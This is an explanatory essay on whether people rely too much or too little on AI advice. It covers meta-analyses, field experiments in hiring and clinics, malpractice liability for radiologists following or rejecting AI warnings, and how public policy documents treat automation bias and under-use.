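Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the task requires no personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task that meets both conditions. When both conditions held, people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

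This explains much of the disagreement between studies, but one of the two conditions is nearly circular, since people can be expected to prefer AI for tasks they think it does better. The capability ratings also came from coders, not from the participants whose choices they were meant to explain. And the two conditions leave a lot unexplained. In the paper's supplement, an analysis without outliers gave an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for tasks that met both conditions, so a new study of such a task could still find a mild preference for humans.

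Whether people seem averse to AI on average depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose, so an overall average can mislead. Tasks that met both of the framework's conditions supplied only about a quarter of the effect sizes in that analysis. If they had supplied about 65%, the two results above would have cancelled out, leaving an average preference of zero.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). If one random person responds to an AI and another to a human, the person responding to the human will be more favourable about 56% of the time. The full results, which the researchers posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, show how the preference changed.

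| Year of publication | All responses | Beliefs, such as judgments of competence | Behaviour and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.19 |

In the most recent studies in the review, people no longer rated AI as less competent than humans, but they were still a little less willing to use it. The newest study is from 2023, so the review is weak evidence about people who now use far better systems every day.

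The alternative to AI also matters. People preferred human experts to AI (*d* = −0.27) but showed no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). This helps explain the results of Logg and colleagues, whose participants mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary people. People also resisted AI that acted largely on its own (−0.28) but showed no clear resistance to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). This fits the finding that people are more willing to use a model when they have a little control over it.

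Other explanations had less support. Resistance was about the same for subjective tasks (−0.26) as for objective ones (−0.19), and whether the AI took account of a person's uniqueness made no significant difference. The studies compared differ in many ways, so these results don't refute the experiments by Longoni, Castelo and their colleagues, but they suggest that neither mechanism explains much of the overall pattern.

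The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that a physical robot made appreciation stronger, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most resistance to robots, though from only 13 effect sizes.

### What people say and what they do

Most of this research measures what people say. Only 67 of the 440 effects in Zehnle and colleagues' review measured real behaviour, and only 21 came from outside a laboratory or survey. The review's abstract reports that resistance shrinks as studies become more realistic. In the posted results, resistance was weaker for real behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23) and for choices with money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22), but slightly stronger in the field (−0.25 against −0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. Neither review gives good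 reason to assume that surveys predict how people use a system.

In an experiment at the US military academy at West Point, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After each answer, the cadets usually received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

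The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public. The share who found it exciting exceeded the share who did not by 80 percentage points, compared with 62 among the public. But the cadets followed recommendations less, changing their answer 6.5% of the time in the paper's main comparison, compared with 11.6% for the public. (A summary table in the same paper has 14% and 23%, a similar ratio.) Whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly responded to this information.

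Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Defense One (2026) went further and reported that cadets can be trained to be more appropriately sceptical, but the study can't show this because nobody assigned the training at random. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve.

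That gap alone could explain why cadets switched less. The researchers deliberately made about half of the recommendations wrong. If the practice scores carried over, a cadet who disagreed with a recommendation was right 77% of the time and had good reason to ignore it. Someone who was guessing lost almost nothing by switching. The cadets' response to testing is also hard to judge, because it would be sensible in real life, but the "extensively tested" sources in this experiment were no more accurate than the others.

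### Job applicants and clinicians

A hiring experiment in the Philippines provides better evidence about real choices. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

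eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer, even though about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems and applicants rated the AI as much less natural than a human. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, and more of the applicants started work and stayed.

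Job applicants' choice of an AI interviewer is a strong counterexample to the idea that people avoid AI when the stakes are high. It doesn't show that they trusted the AI's judgment, because a human still decided whether to hire them. Many may have chosen it because they could get an interview sooner. Experiments that present human and automated advice instantly on the same screen largely leave out convenience, which may drive much of the everyday use of AI.

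If the 12% average also applied to the applicants who insisted on a human interviewer, they reduced their chance of an offer. But they may have been people who come across better with a human, and the average can't rule that out.

A 2025 study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi tested AI advice that clinicians could ignore. A language model checked clinicians' notes during each visit and showed one group a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a potentially serious error. The model also checked the comparison group's notes but didn't show them the signals. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the signals.

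Giving clinicians the tool was not enough to make them act on its warnings. At first, both groups ended roughly 35% to 40% of visits with a red signal still showing. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and tracked how they used the tool. The share fell to about 20% among those who could see the signals and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The early neglect of the warnings looks like under-reliance, since paying more attention to them went with fewer errors. But coaching mostly corrected it, which probably would not have happened if the clinicians had a deep aversion to machines. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, helped run the study, so it would be worth repeating without the company's involvement.

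### Whether people use advice too little or too much

A preference for human advice is an error only if the human advice is worse. Zehnle and colleagues could not classify the AI's performance as better, equal or worse than the human's for 275 of their 440 effects, so those effects don't show whether people chose badly. People clearly preferred humans when the AI was known to be worse (−0.53), as they should have, but had no clear preference when it was known to be better (−0.11), which suggests under-reliance.

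Measuring the error requires knowing how much weight the advice deserves. If a person's estimates have a typical error of *P* and the system's have a typical error of *S*, and the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the best weight on the system's advice is

*P*² / (*P*² + *S*²).

Typical error here means the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily. People should give advice from one equally accurate stranger a weight of 50%. The average of 314 such strangers' guesses has a squared error 314 times smaller, so it should get a weight of 314/315, or almost 100%.

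Logg and colleagues compared advice from a stranger with an algorithm's average in an experiment with 671 people. Participants gave the stranger's advice a weight of 24%, which was 26 percentage points too low, and the algorithm's average a weight of 34%, which was 66 points too low. A person can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's (algorithm appreciation) while still giving it too little weight.

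The example also suggests that the problem is better described as a weak response to the quality of advice than as a bias for or against machines. Advice from 314 people should have received twice as much weight as advice from one, but people increased its weight by only ten points. Bids for the diagram-drawing tool also rose by much less than its higher success rates were worth. People who respond this weakly to quality will use excellent advice too little and poor advice too much.

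Researchers may largely determine whether they find too little reliance or too much when they choose the quality of the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that outperformed almost everyone, so people could err mainly by using it too little. Experiments on automation bias deliberately include many wrong answers, which makes it easy to rely on the system too much. Neither design can show which error is more common at work, where the quality of the advice depends on the system in use.

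To find out whether people rely on a system too much or too little, researchers would need to study it on ordinary cases, with its real error rate, for long enough that people see its mistakes about as often as they normally would. They could hide the advice in a random sample of cases to measure how well people do without it. In other cases, they could have people record an answer before seeing the advice, then measure how much they change it. With the true outcomes, researchers could compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight that would have made their answers most accurate. If a group of doctors gave a system's advice a weight of 40% when the best weight was 70%, they would be under-relying on it, regardless of what they said about AI in a survey.

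One such study would answer the question only for one system and one group of users. A general answer would require many studies, on tasks that represent where people actually use automated advice, because the mix of tasks can reverse the average result. The studies would also have to record what happens to people who go against the system or follow it when it is wrong. A doctor who believes the advice may still reject it for fear of a lawsuit, and researchers who measured only how much weight the doctor gave it would mistake that fear for distrust.

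## Who is blamed for ignoring or following a machine

A radiologist looks at a brain scan and sees no bleeding, but the software has flagged some. Ordering a second scan has almost no downside for the radiologist. Sending the patient home is a bigger personal risk, because if the software was right, a lawyer can show its warning to a jury. Some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The radiologist may therefore order the scan even if such scans, on average, do patients more harm than good.

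Suppose a missed bleed does 100 times as much harm as an unneeded scan. By the break-even rule for overrides, a scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 1/101, or about 1%. If a missed bleed costs the radiologist an average of $10,000 in legal trouble and an unneeded scan costs them $10, the radiologist is personally better off ordering the scan whenever the chance is above 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 0.5% chance, five have a bleed. Counting one unneeded scan as one unit of harm, scanning nobody does 500 units (5 × 100) and scanning everybody does 995, but the radiologist is still personally better off scanning everybody.

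In that case, fear of a lawsuit makes doctors rely too much on the software's alarms. It can also make them rely too little on its all-clears, so they may order scans that both the software and the evidence suggest are unnecessary. Patients mostly sue radiologists over missed findings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites 1995 data from Cook County, Illinois, where most radiology lawsuits alleged a missed diagnosis, and *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports a similar pattern in Britain.

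### The standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by failing to meet the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given in the same circumstances, so a doctor can be wrong without being in breach.

In English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. This test comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who was injured during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no relaxant drugs. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use the drugs, and the hospital won. *Bolitho*, a 1997 case, added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis. In the United States, a jury usually decides negligence after hearing experts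 hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves.

The table shows who risks a claim when a doctor follows or departs from a system's advice.

| | Doctor follows the system | Doctor departs from the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | The patient usually does well, so a claim is unlikely. | The patient may sue the doctor and use the system's advice as evidence. |
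| System is wrong | The patient may sue the doctor, and perhaps the hospital or developer. | The doctor prevents an injury, so nobody has a claim. |

Doctors get no legal reward for correcting a system's mistake, and often nobody learns that they did. They also face little legal risk from following a false alarm, because an unneeded scan seldom does enough harm to justify a lawsuit.

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analysed eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from standard care, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. If so, the law gives doctors a reason to reject a system's advice to depart from standard care, even when the advice is good.

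### Rejecting advice about a cancer drug

Experiments with potential jurors contradict that prediction. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

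*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. A higher rating means participants judged the decision more reasonable.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI in favour | Standard dose, AI against | Unusual dose, AI in favour | Unusual dose, AI against |
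|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, the AI's support raised the American ratings by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68. By 2023, these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues count this as a successful replication, and the pattern held, but the effect of the AI's support was only about a third as large. Slightly different wording may explain part of the drop.

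A doctor can only accept or reject what the AI recommends. When it recommended the standard dose, every group thought better of doctors who accepted. When it recommended the unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose were not clearly protected from blame. In both American samples, the two highest ratings went to doctors who had followed advice that turned out to be wrong, so these participants were more forgiving of over-reliance than of under-reliance.

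### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2025 experiment on missed diagnoses. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were lower when the AI had missed it too.

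Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Compared with no AI, an AI that caught the bleed raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while one that missed it lowered the share by only about six. With five versions of the story, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

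The jurors may have been partly right. A warning is evidence, so it gives a radiologist more reason to look again. How much more depends on how often the warnings are false. If 95 of every 100 are false, a careful radiologist will reject most of them and will occasionally be wrong.

Information about error rates made jurors more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling people how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to about a third. Fewer people also sided with the patient when they were told how often the AI's warnings were false. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right unless they are told its error rates.

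Blame also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. In a later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Of those told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the warning, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI, so reading twice seems to remove most of the extra blame for rejecting the warning.

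A hospital could adopt double reading to win lawsuits and use more of its radiologists' time without finding more bleeds. In the heart-sound study, doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate than the other doctors. It's also unclear from the juror experiment whether jurors were impressed by the second look or by the independence of the first.

Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Mock verdicts still matter for settlements, because each side's offer depends on what it expects a jury to do. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the resulting pressure in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the radiologist's caution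 then leads to anxiety and additional tests for patients.

### Whether doctors must use a better system

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that doctors may become liable for not using a system at all, as well as for their decision to follow or ignore one. They predicted that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines for a type of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better at it.

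Froomkin and colleagues worried that this rule would correct under-reliance at first but eventually cause over-reliance. Doctors and machines may initially do better together because they make different mistakes, but as the machines improve, disagreeing with them will become legally dangerous. Hospitals may then leave diagnosis to the machines, and there will be fewer independent human diagnoses to check or retrain them against. Froomkin and colleagues therefore wanted the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

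Such a duty has some precedent. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye specialists negligent for not giving a woman under 40 a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people so young. Few American courts have followed that decision. English courts can also reject a common medical practice if it fails the logic test in *Bolitho*.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, replies that better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty in English law. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in the case, who may be unable to tell whether it was tested on patients like theirs. Courts also weigh accuracy against the severity of the possible harm and the cost of precautions, and the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of which it considers legally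 necessary.

Berz thinks doctors could have a duty to use a system once regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to explain why. A poor match between the system and the patient would be a good reason, but general unease would not.

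The argument that an individual doctor may be more accurate than the machine is stronger legally than empirically. The 2019 chest X-ray system was more accurate than 78% of radiologists, and most doctors have no records showing that they are among the other 22%. In court, however, the patient has the burden of proof and may be just as unable to show that the doctor is among the 78%.

Berz also thinks doctors should have a duty to follow a system's output only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave that answer. Experiments cast doubt on this condition, because explanations often led people to accept more advice without helping them recognise which advice was right. Telling doctors how often the system is wrong about similar patients would probably be more useful.

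Both sides expect a duty to use some systems, but they disagree about whether accuracy alone is enough to create it. For example, a British breast-screening clinic that still uses two unaided readers is following accepted practice, whatever the Swedish trial found. If the EDITH trial succeeds and NICE recommends the software, the same clinic will need a good reason not to use it. In the United States, the law professor David Simon expects the standard to change gradually and by subspecialty, as enough doctors adopt the technology, according to Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026).

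The law can also require people to use a system without requiring them to follow it. A court could expect a radiologist to run the software and still accept a reasoned decision to reject its answer. The danger that Froomkin and colleagues describe arises when people have a duty to use the system and juries punish them for disagreeing with it. The mock jurors' responses suggest that juries already do this.

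### The law in late 2026

English law does not yet impose a general duty to use or follow AI. The law firm Kennedys suggests such a duty could develop through the rules on consent, which require doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives. A doctor might have to mention that an AI reading is available long before having to use one.

American law still places most of the risk on doctors. No federal statute divides responsibility when AI influences care, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), and there are few precedents. A device manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for interpreting the information. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that the developer of heart-screening software escaped liability in an Alabama case about a patient's death because its licence left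 final decisions to doctors. The article also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, as saying that courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible. It is too early to say which way the law will go.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, wants to move the risk away from its members. In October, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the group's framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs.

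In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants the organisations involved to be liable for harmful errors.

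Doctors may already be able to shift some blame to hospitals. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, discusses guidance for health care organisations from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. A doctor facing a lawsuit could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for making sure the system was safe.

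### A rule that treats both errors alike

Liability would favour neither error if a doctor's expected personal cost were proportional to the harm. In the brain-scan example, a missed bleed costs the radiologist $10,000 for 100 units of harm, or $100 per unit, while an unneeded scan costs $10 per unit. The law could remove the imbalance by raising the cost of an unneeded scan to $100 or by lowering the cost of a missed bleed to $1,000. Either change would move the radiologist's threshold for ordering a scan to 1%, the best threshold for patients.

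Making doctors pay for every error would be hard, since hardly anyone will sue over one unneeded scan. A more practical rule would hold doctors liable only if their decision was unreasonable given what they knew at the time, whether they had followed an automated system's advice or rejected it. If courts applied this rule accurately, a doctor who chose the option with the lowest expected harm would never lose a case and would have no legal reason to choose anything else.

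Malpractice law already aims at something like this, but jurors know what happened to the patient. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to a jury. Courts could reduce this hindsight bias by routinely telling jurors how often the system's warnings and all-clears are wrong. They could also ask experts to judge the scan among many others, without knowing the patient's outcome.

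No-fault compensation would also remove the imbalance. A public fund would pay injured patients without proof of negligence, as in New Zealand, so doctors wouldn't pay for either error. They would also lose a financial reason to be careful, and regulators would have to deal with careless doctors another way. Berz thinks such schemes may be worth considering where nobody can establish who caused the harm.

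The AMA's proposal could protect a doctor who followed a wrong all-clear but might not protect one who rejected a correct warning. This would discourage needless tests after an all-clear, but it would also give doctors less reason to question one. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by counting a reasoned rejection as using the product "as intended". If developers had to pay for missed diagnoses, they might protect themselves by making their systems flag more healthy patients.

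### What claims data would show

Court records can't yet show which error costs doctors more, partly because lawsuits over new imaging technology have taken years to appear. In the same Cook County data, the first came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four after MRI. Most settlements also stay out of the public record, so malpractice insurers are more likely than courts to have useful evidence.

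Insurers would need to record whether an AI was in use, what it recommended and whether the doctor followed it. They would also need to know how many similar errors never led to a claim. Suppose patients sued over 30 of every 1,000 tumours that doctors missed after an AI had flagged them, but 15 of every 1,000 that doctors missed when the AI also missed them, and the same share when no AI was in use. If average payments were equal, missing a tumour after rejecting a correct warning would cost doctors twice as much, on average, as missing one without AI. Insurers could then compare these costs with those of unneeded biopsies and scans, relative to the harm each error does.

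Researchers still have to find out whether doctors respond to these costs. The radiologists looking for blood clots may have rejected fewer of the AI's positive results in the second year partly because they worried about leaving a record of disagreement. A group of hospitals could test this by permanently saving the AI's warnings, with each hospital starting on a randomly chosen date. If radiologists then rejected fewer warnings and the additional follow-up tests found almost no disease, fear of liability would be causing over-reliance, but if those tests found enough disease to justify the false alarms, the fear would be correcting under-reliance.

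## How public advice weighs the two errors

Governments and expert bodies try to prevent bad decisions about AI by advising people on how to work with automated systems. Complete advice would cover both over-reliance and under-reliance and explain how much of one to accept to avoid the other. Most official advice on human oversight concentrates on over-reliance, while under-use gets more attention in documents about economic growth and modernising government.

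### Warnings about trusting AI too much

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. In a section on human autonomy, they discuss the causes of automation bias and several possible remedies, including making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. The only drawback of under-use they mention there is that forcing people to work without AI could "limit the benefits of AI usage".

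This is partly a matter of scope, since Bengio and colleagues state that they focus on risks and that AI can also bring significant benefits. But the focus affects how they present evidence. They report from the emissions experiment that people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took more effort, but not that overall accuracy hardly changed. (They also understate one harm of relying on AI, by giving the Polish endoscopists' six-point decline as 6%.)

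Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm. Both sides concern protection from AI. The dilemma doesn't include what people may lose by going without a useful system while the evidence comes in.

The European Union's AI Act warns about over-reliance in its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The human oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the article names. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, but the article does not warn against rejecting good advice.

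The wording treats automatic reliance as a problem in itself, although relying automatically on a well-tested blood-cell counter is sensible. But overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations, which should make them somewhat less likely to reject good advice. Article 1 also lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a week before that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, explains that the delay gives the EU time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national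 authorities.

A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law focuses on suppliers and neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause automation bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides whether staff have two minutes or twenty for each case. The analysis also predicts that the law's requirement will be hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that the warning exists but can't easily tell whether anyone had it in mind when making a decision.

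Military advice also emphasizes over-reliance. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for training that helps personnel make sound judgments about these systems and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for careful consideration of risks and benefits, but doesn't name under-reliance as an error. Training against automation bias might have helped the Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft, but it would have done little for the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to pay more attention to what their system had recorded.

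### When agreement looks suspicious

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that overseers have real authority to override a system. In Poland, for example, a program sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but many approved them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

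The EDPS also rejects the assumption that people and machines automatically work better together. It warns that combining them can lead to "overreliance on automation or, conversely, hesitation to override flawed recommendations". Both are forms of over-reliance, despite the "conversely", because someone who hesitates to override a flawed recommendation usually follows it. The passage does mention that people may struggle to trust a system's output, which could lead to under-reliance.

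The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how often people follow a system's recommendations, to find out whether oversight is genuine. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, whose recommendations police officers followed in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this could reflect trust in the program, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgment.

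Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that European data protection authorities and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This gives organisations that want to avoid the stricter rules for automated decisions a reason to encourage overrides, whether or not they are correct.

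A high rate of agreement with a system can be a sign of blind trust, but it can also be correct. Suppose again that a system is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a person in 800, and that their errors are independent. The person is right and the system wrong in 40 cases, so an ideal overseer would override the system 40 times and agree with it 96% of the time. An overseer who agreed 95% of the time would override it 50 times, and at least ten of those overrides would be wrong. If the organisation demanded a 10% override rate as proof of real oversight, staff would have to override the system 100 times. At most 40 of those overrides could be correct, so errors would rise from the 50 the system makes alone to at least 70.

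Auditors would learn more from the results of overrides than from their number. The EDPS suggests that staff could record their own decision before they see the system's, to help detect automation bias. With these records and the true outcomes, auditors could measure both errors by counting how often people gave up a right answer to follow the system, and how often they kept a wrong one when the system was right.

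### Advice to use AI more

The European Parliament takes the opposite position on a web page that introduces the public to AI's opportunities and threats. It states that "underuse of AI is considered as a major threat", and warns of economic stagnation and poor implementation of programmes such as the European Green Deal. It lists public mistrust, weak infrastructure and low investment among the possible causes of underuse. It also warns about overuse, but mainly means investing in AI that proves useless or applying it to unsuitable tasks, rather than trusting a wrong answer from a generally useful system.

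The OECD warns in its 2025 report on AI in government, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, that over-reliance on AI can let errors spread and damage public trust. It also warns that governments that don't adopt AI may fall behind the private sector.

In April 2025, the White House budget office instructed US federal agencies to use more AI and remove barriers to its use, in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum also requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor them and provide human oversight.

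An agency can waive one of these safeguards if it concludes in writing that following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. This provision is a rare official acknowledgement that a precaution can do more harm than it prevents. It is also open to abuse, because the agency that wants to use the system decides whether to waive the safeguard.

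Two other documents name both errors in how people use AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, NIST AI 600-1, in 2024 as a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI (GAI). It warns that experts may be unnecessarily averse to these systems "and thus deprive themselves or others of GAI's beneficial uses", and that people may rely on the systems too much as the systems become more reliable. The words "or others" matter because a doctor who rejects good advice usually harms a patient rather than herself.

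The second document is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up the 40-member panel, which speaks for itself and not for the UN. The panel warns that people who don't know what AI can do "may underuse helpful systems, overtrust unreliable ones", or use general-purpose systems where specialised ones would be safer. It recommends better AI literacy for users, managers, auditors and public officials.

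The United Nations panel also gives an example that helps to estimate the harm from under-use. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening and an existing care network that provided follow-up treatment together saved the sight of thousands of patients. A region without such a network would lose less by declining the same software, because it could treat fewer of the people it identified. Advice simply to use more AI can therefore overstate the benefit in places without the staff or services to act on the results.

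### The documents side by side

The table compares what these documents advise about the two errors. For Bengio and colleagues, it covers only the section on human autonomy.

| Document | Over-reliance | Under-reliance or under-use | How to trade one against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Discusses automation bias at length | One sentence on lost benefits | No rule |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Names automation bias | Not named | No rule, though overseers may reject any output |
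| EDPS | Discusses automation bias at length | Mentions difficulty trusting output | Pay more attention to false positives or false negatives, depending on the context |
| Military declaration | Names automation bias | Not named | General call to consider risks and benefits |
| European Parliament page | Mentions unsuitable uses of AI | Calls underuse a major threat | No rule |
| OECD report | Names over-reliance | Names failure to adopt AI | General support for trustworthy adoption |
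| Memorandum M-25-21 | Requires human oversight of high-impact AI | Tells agencies to remove barriers | Required safeguards, with waivers if they do more harm than good |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Names automation bias and over-reliance | Names aversion and lost benefits | Monitor results, with no rule for weighing the errors |
| United Nations panel | Names overtrust in unreliable systems | Names underuse of helpful systems | Assign people to uncertain, context-dependent or ethical tasks, and to tasks machines can't yet check |

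The European Parliament, the OECD and the White House focus mainly on adoption. The AI Act's oversight rule and the military declaration deal with people who already have a system's output in front of them. An organisation could therefore follow both kinds of advice by adopting AI widely and telling its staff to be suspicious of its output.

That would make sense if people tended to reject systems when they chose once but trusted them too much from case to case. The students who searched for camouflaged soldiers behaved this way. But many bail judges and hiring managers trusted too little from case to case, overriding a system their organisations had already adopted. A warning about automation bias could make such people worse at their jobs. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a warning that turned the trusting person into the undecided one would save two right answers and lose five.

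The warning might also have no effect. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The EDPS cites research in which people became less prone to the bias after experiencing the system's failures during training. An organisation could test the standard warning by giving it to a random half of its overseers and recording how many good and bad recommendations each group rejected.

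### Reasons to warn more about over-reliance

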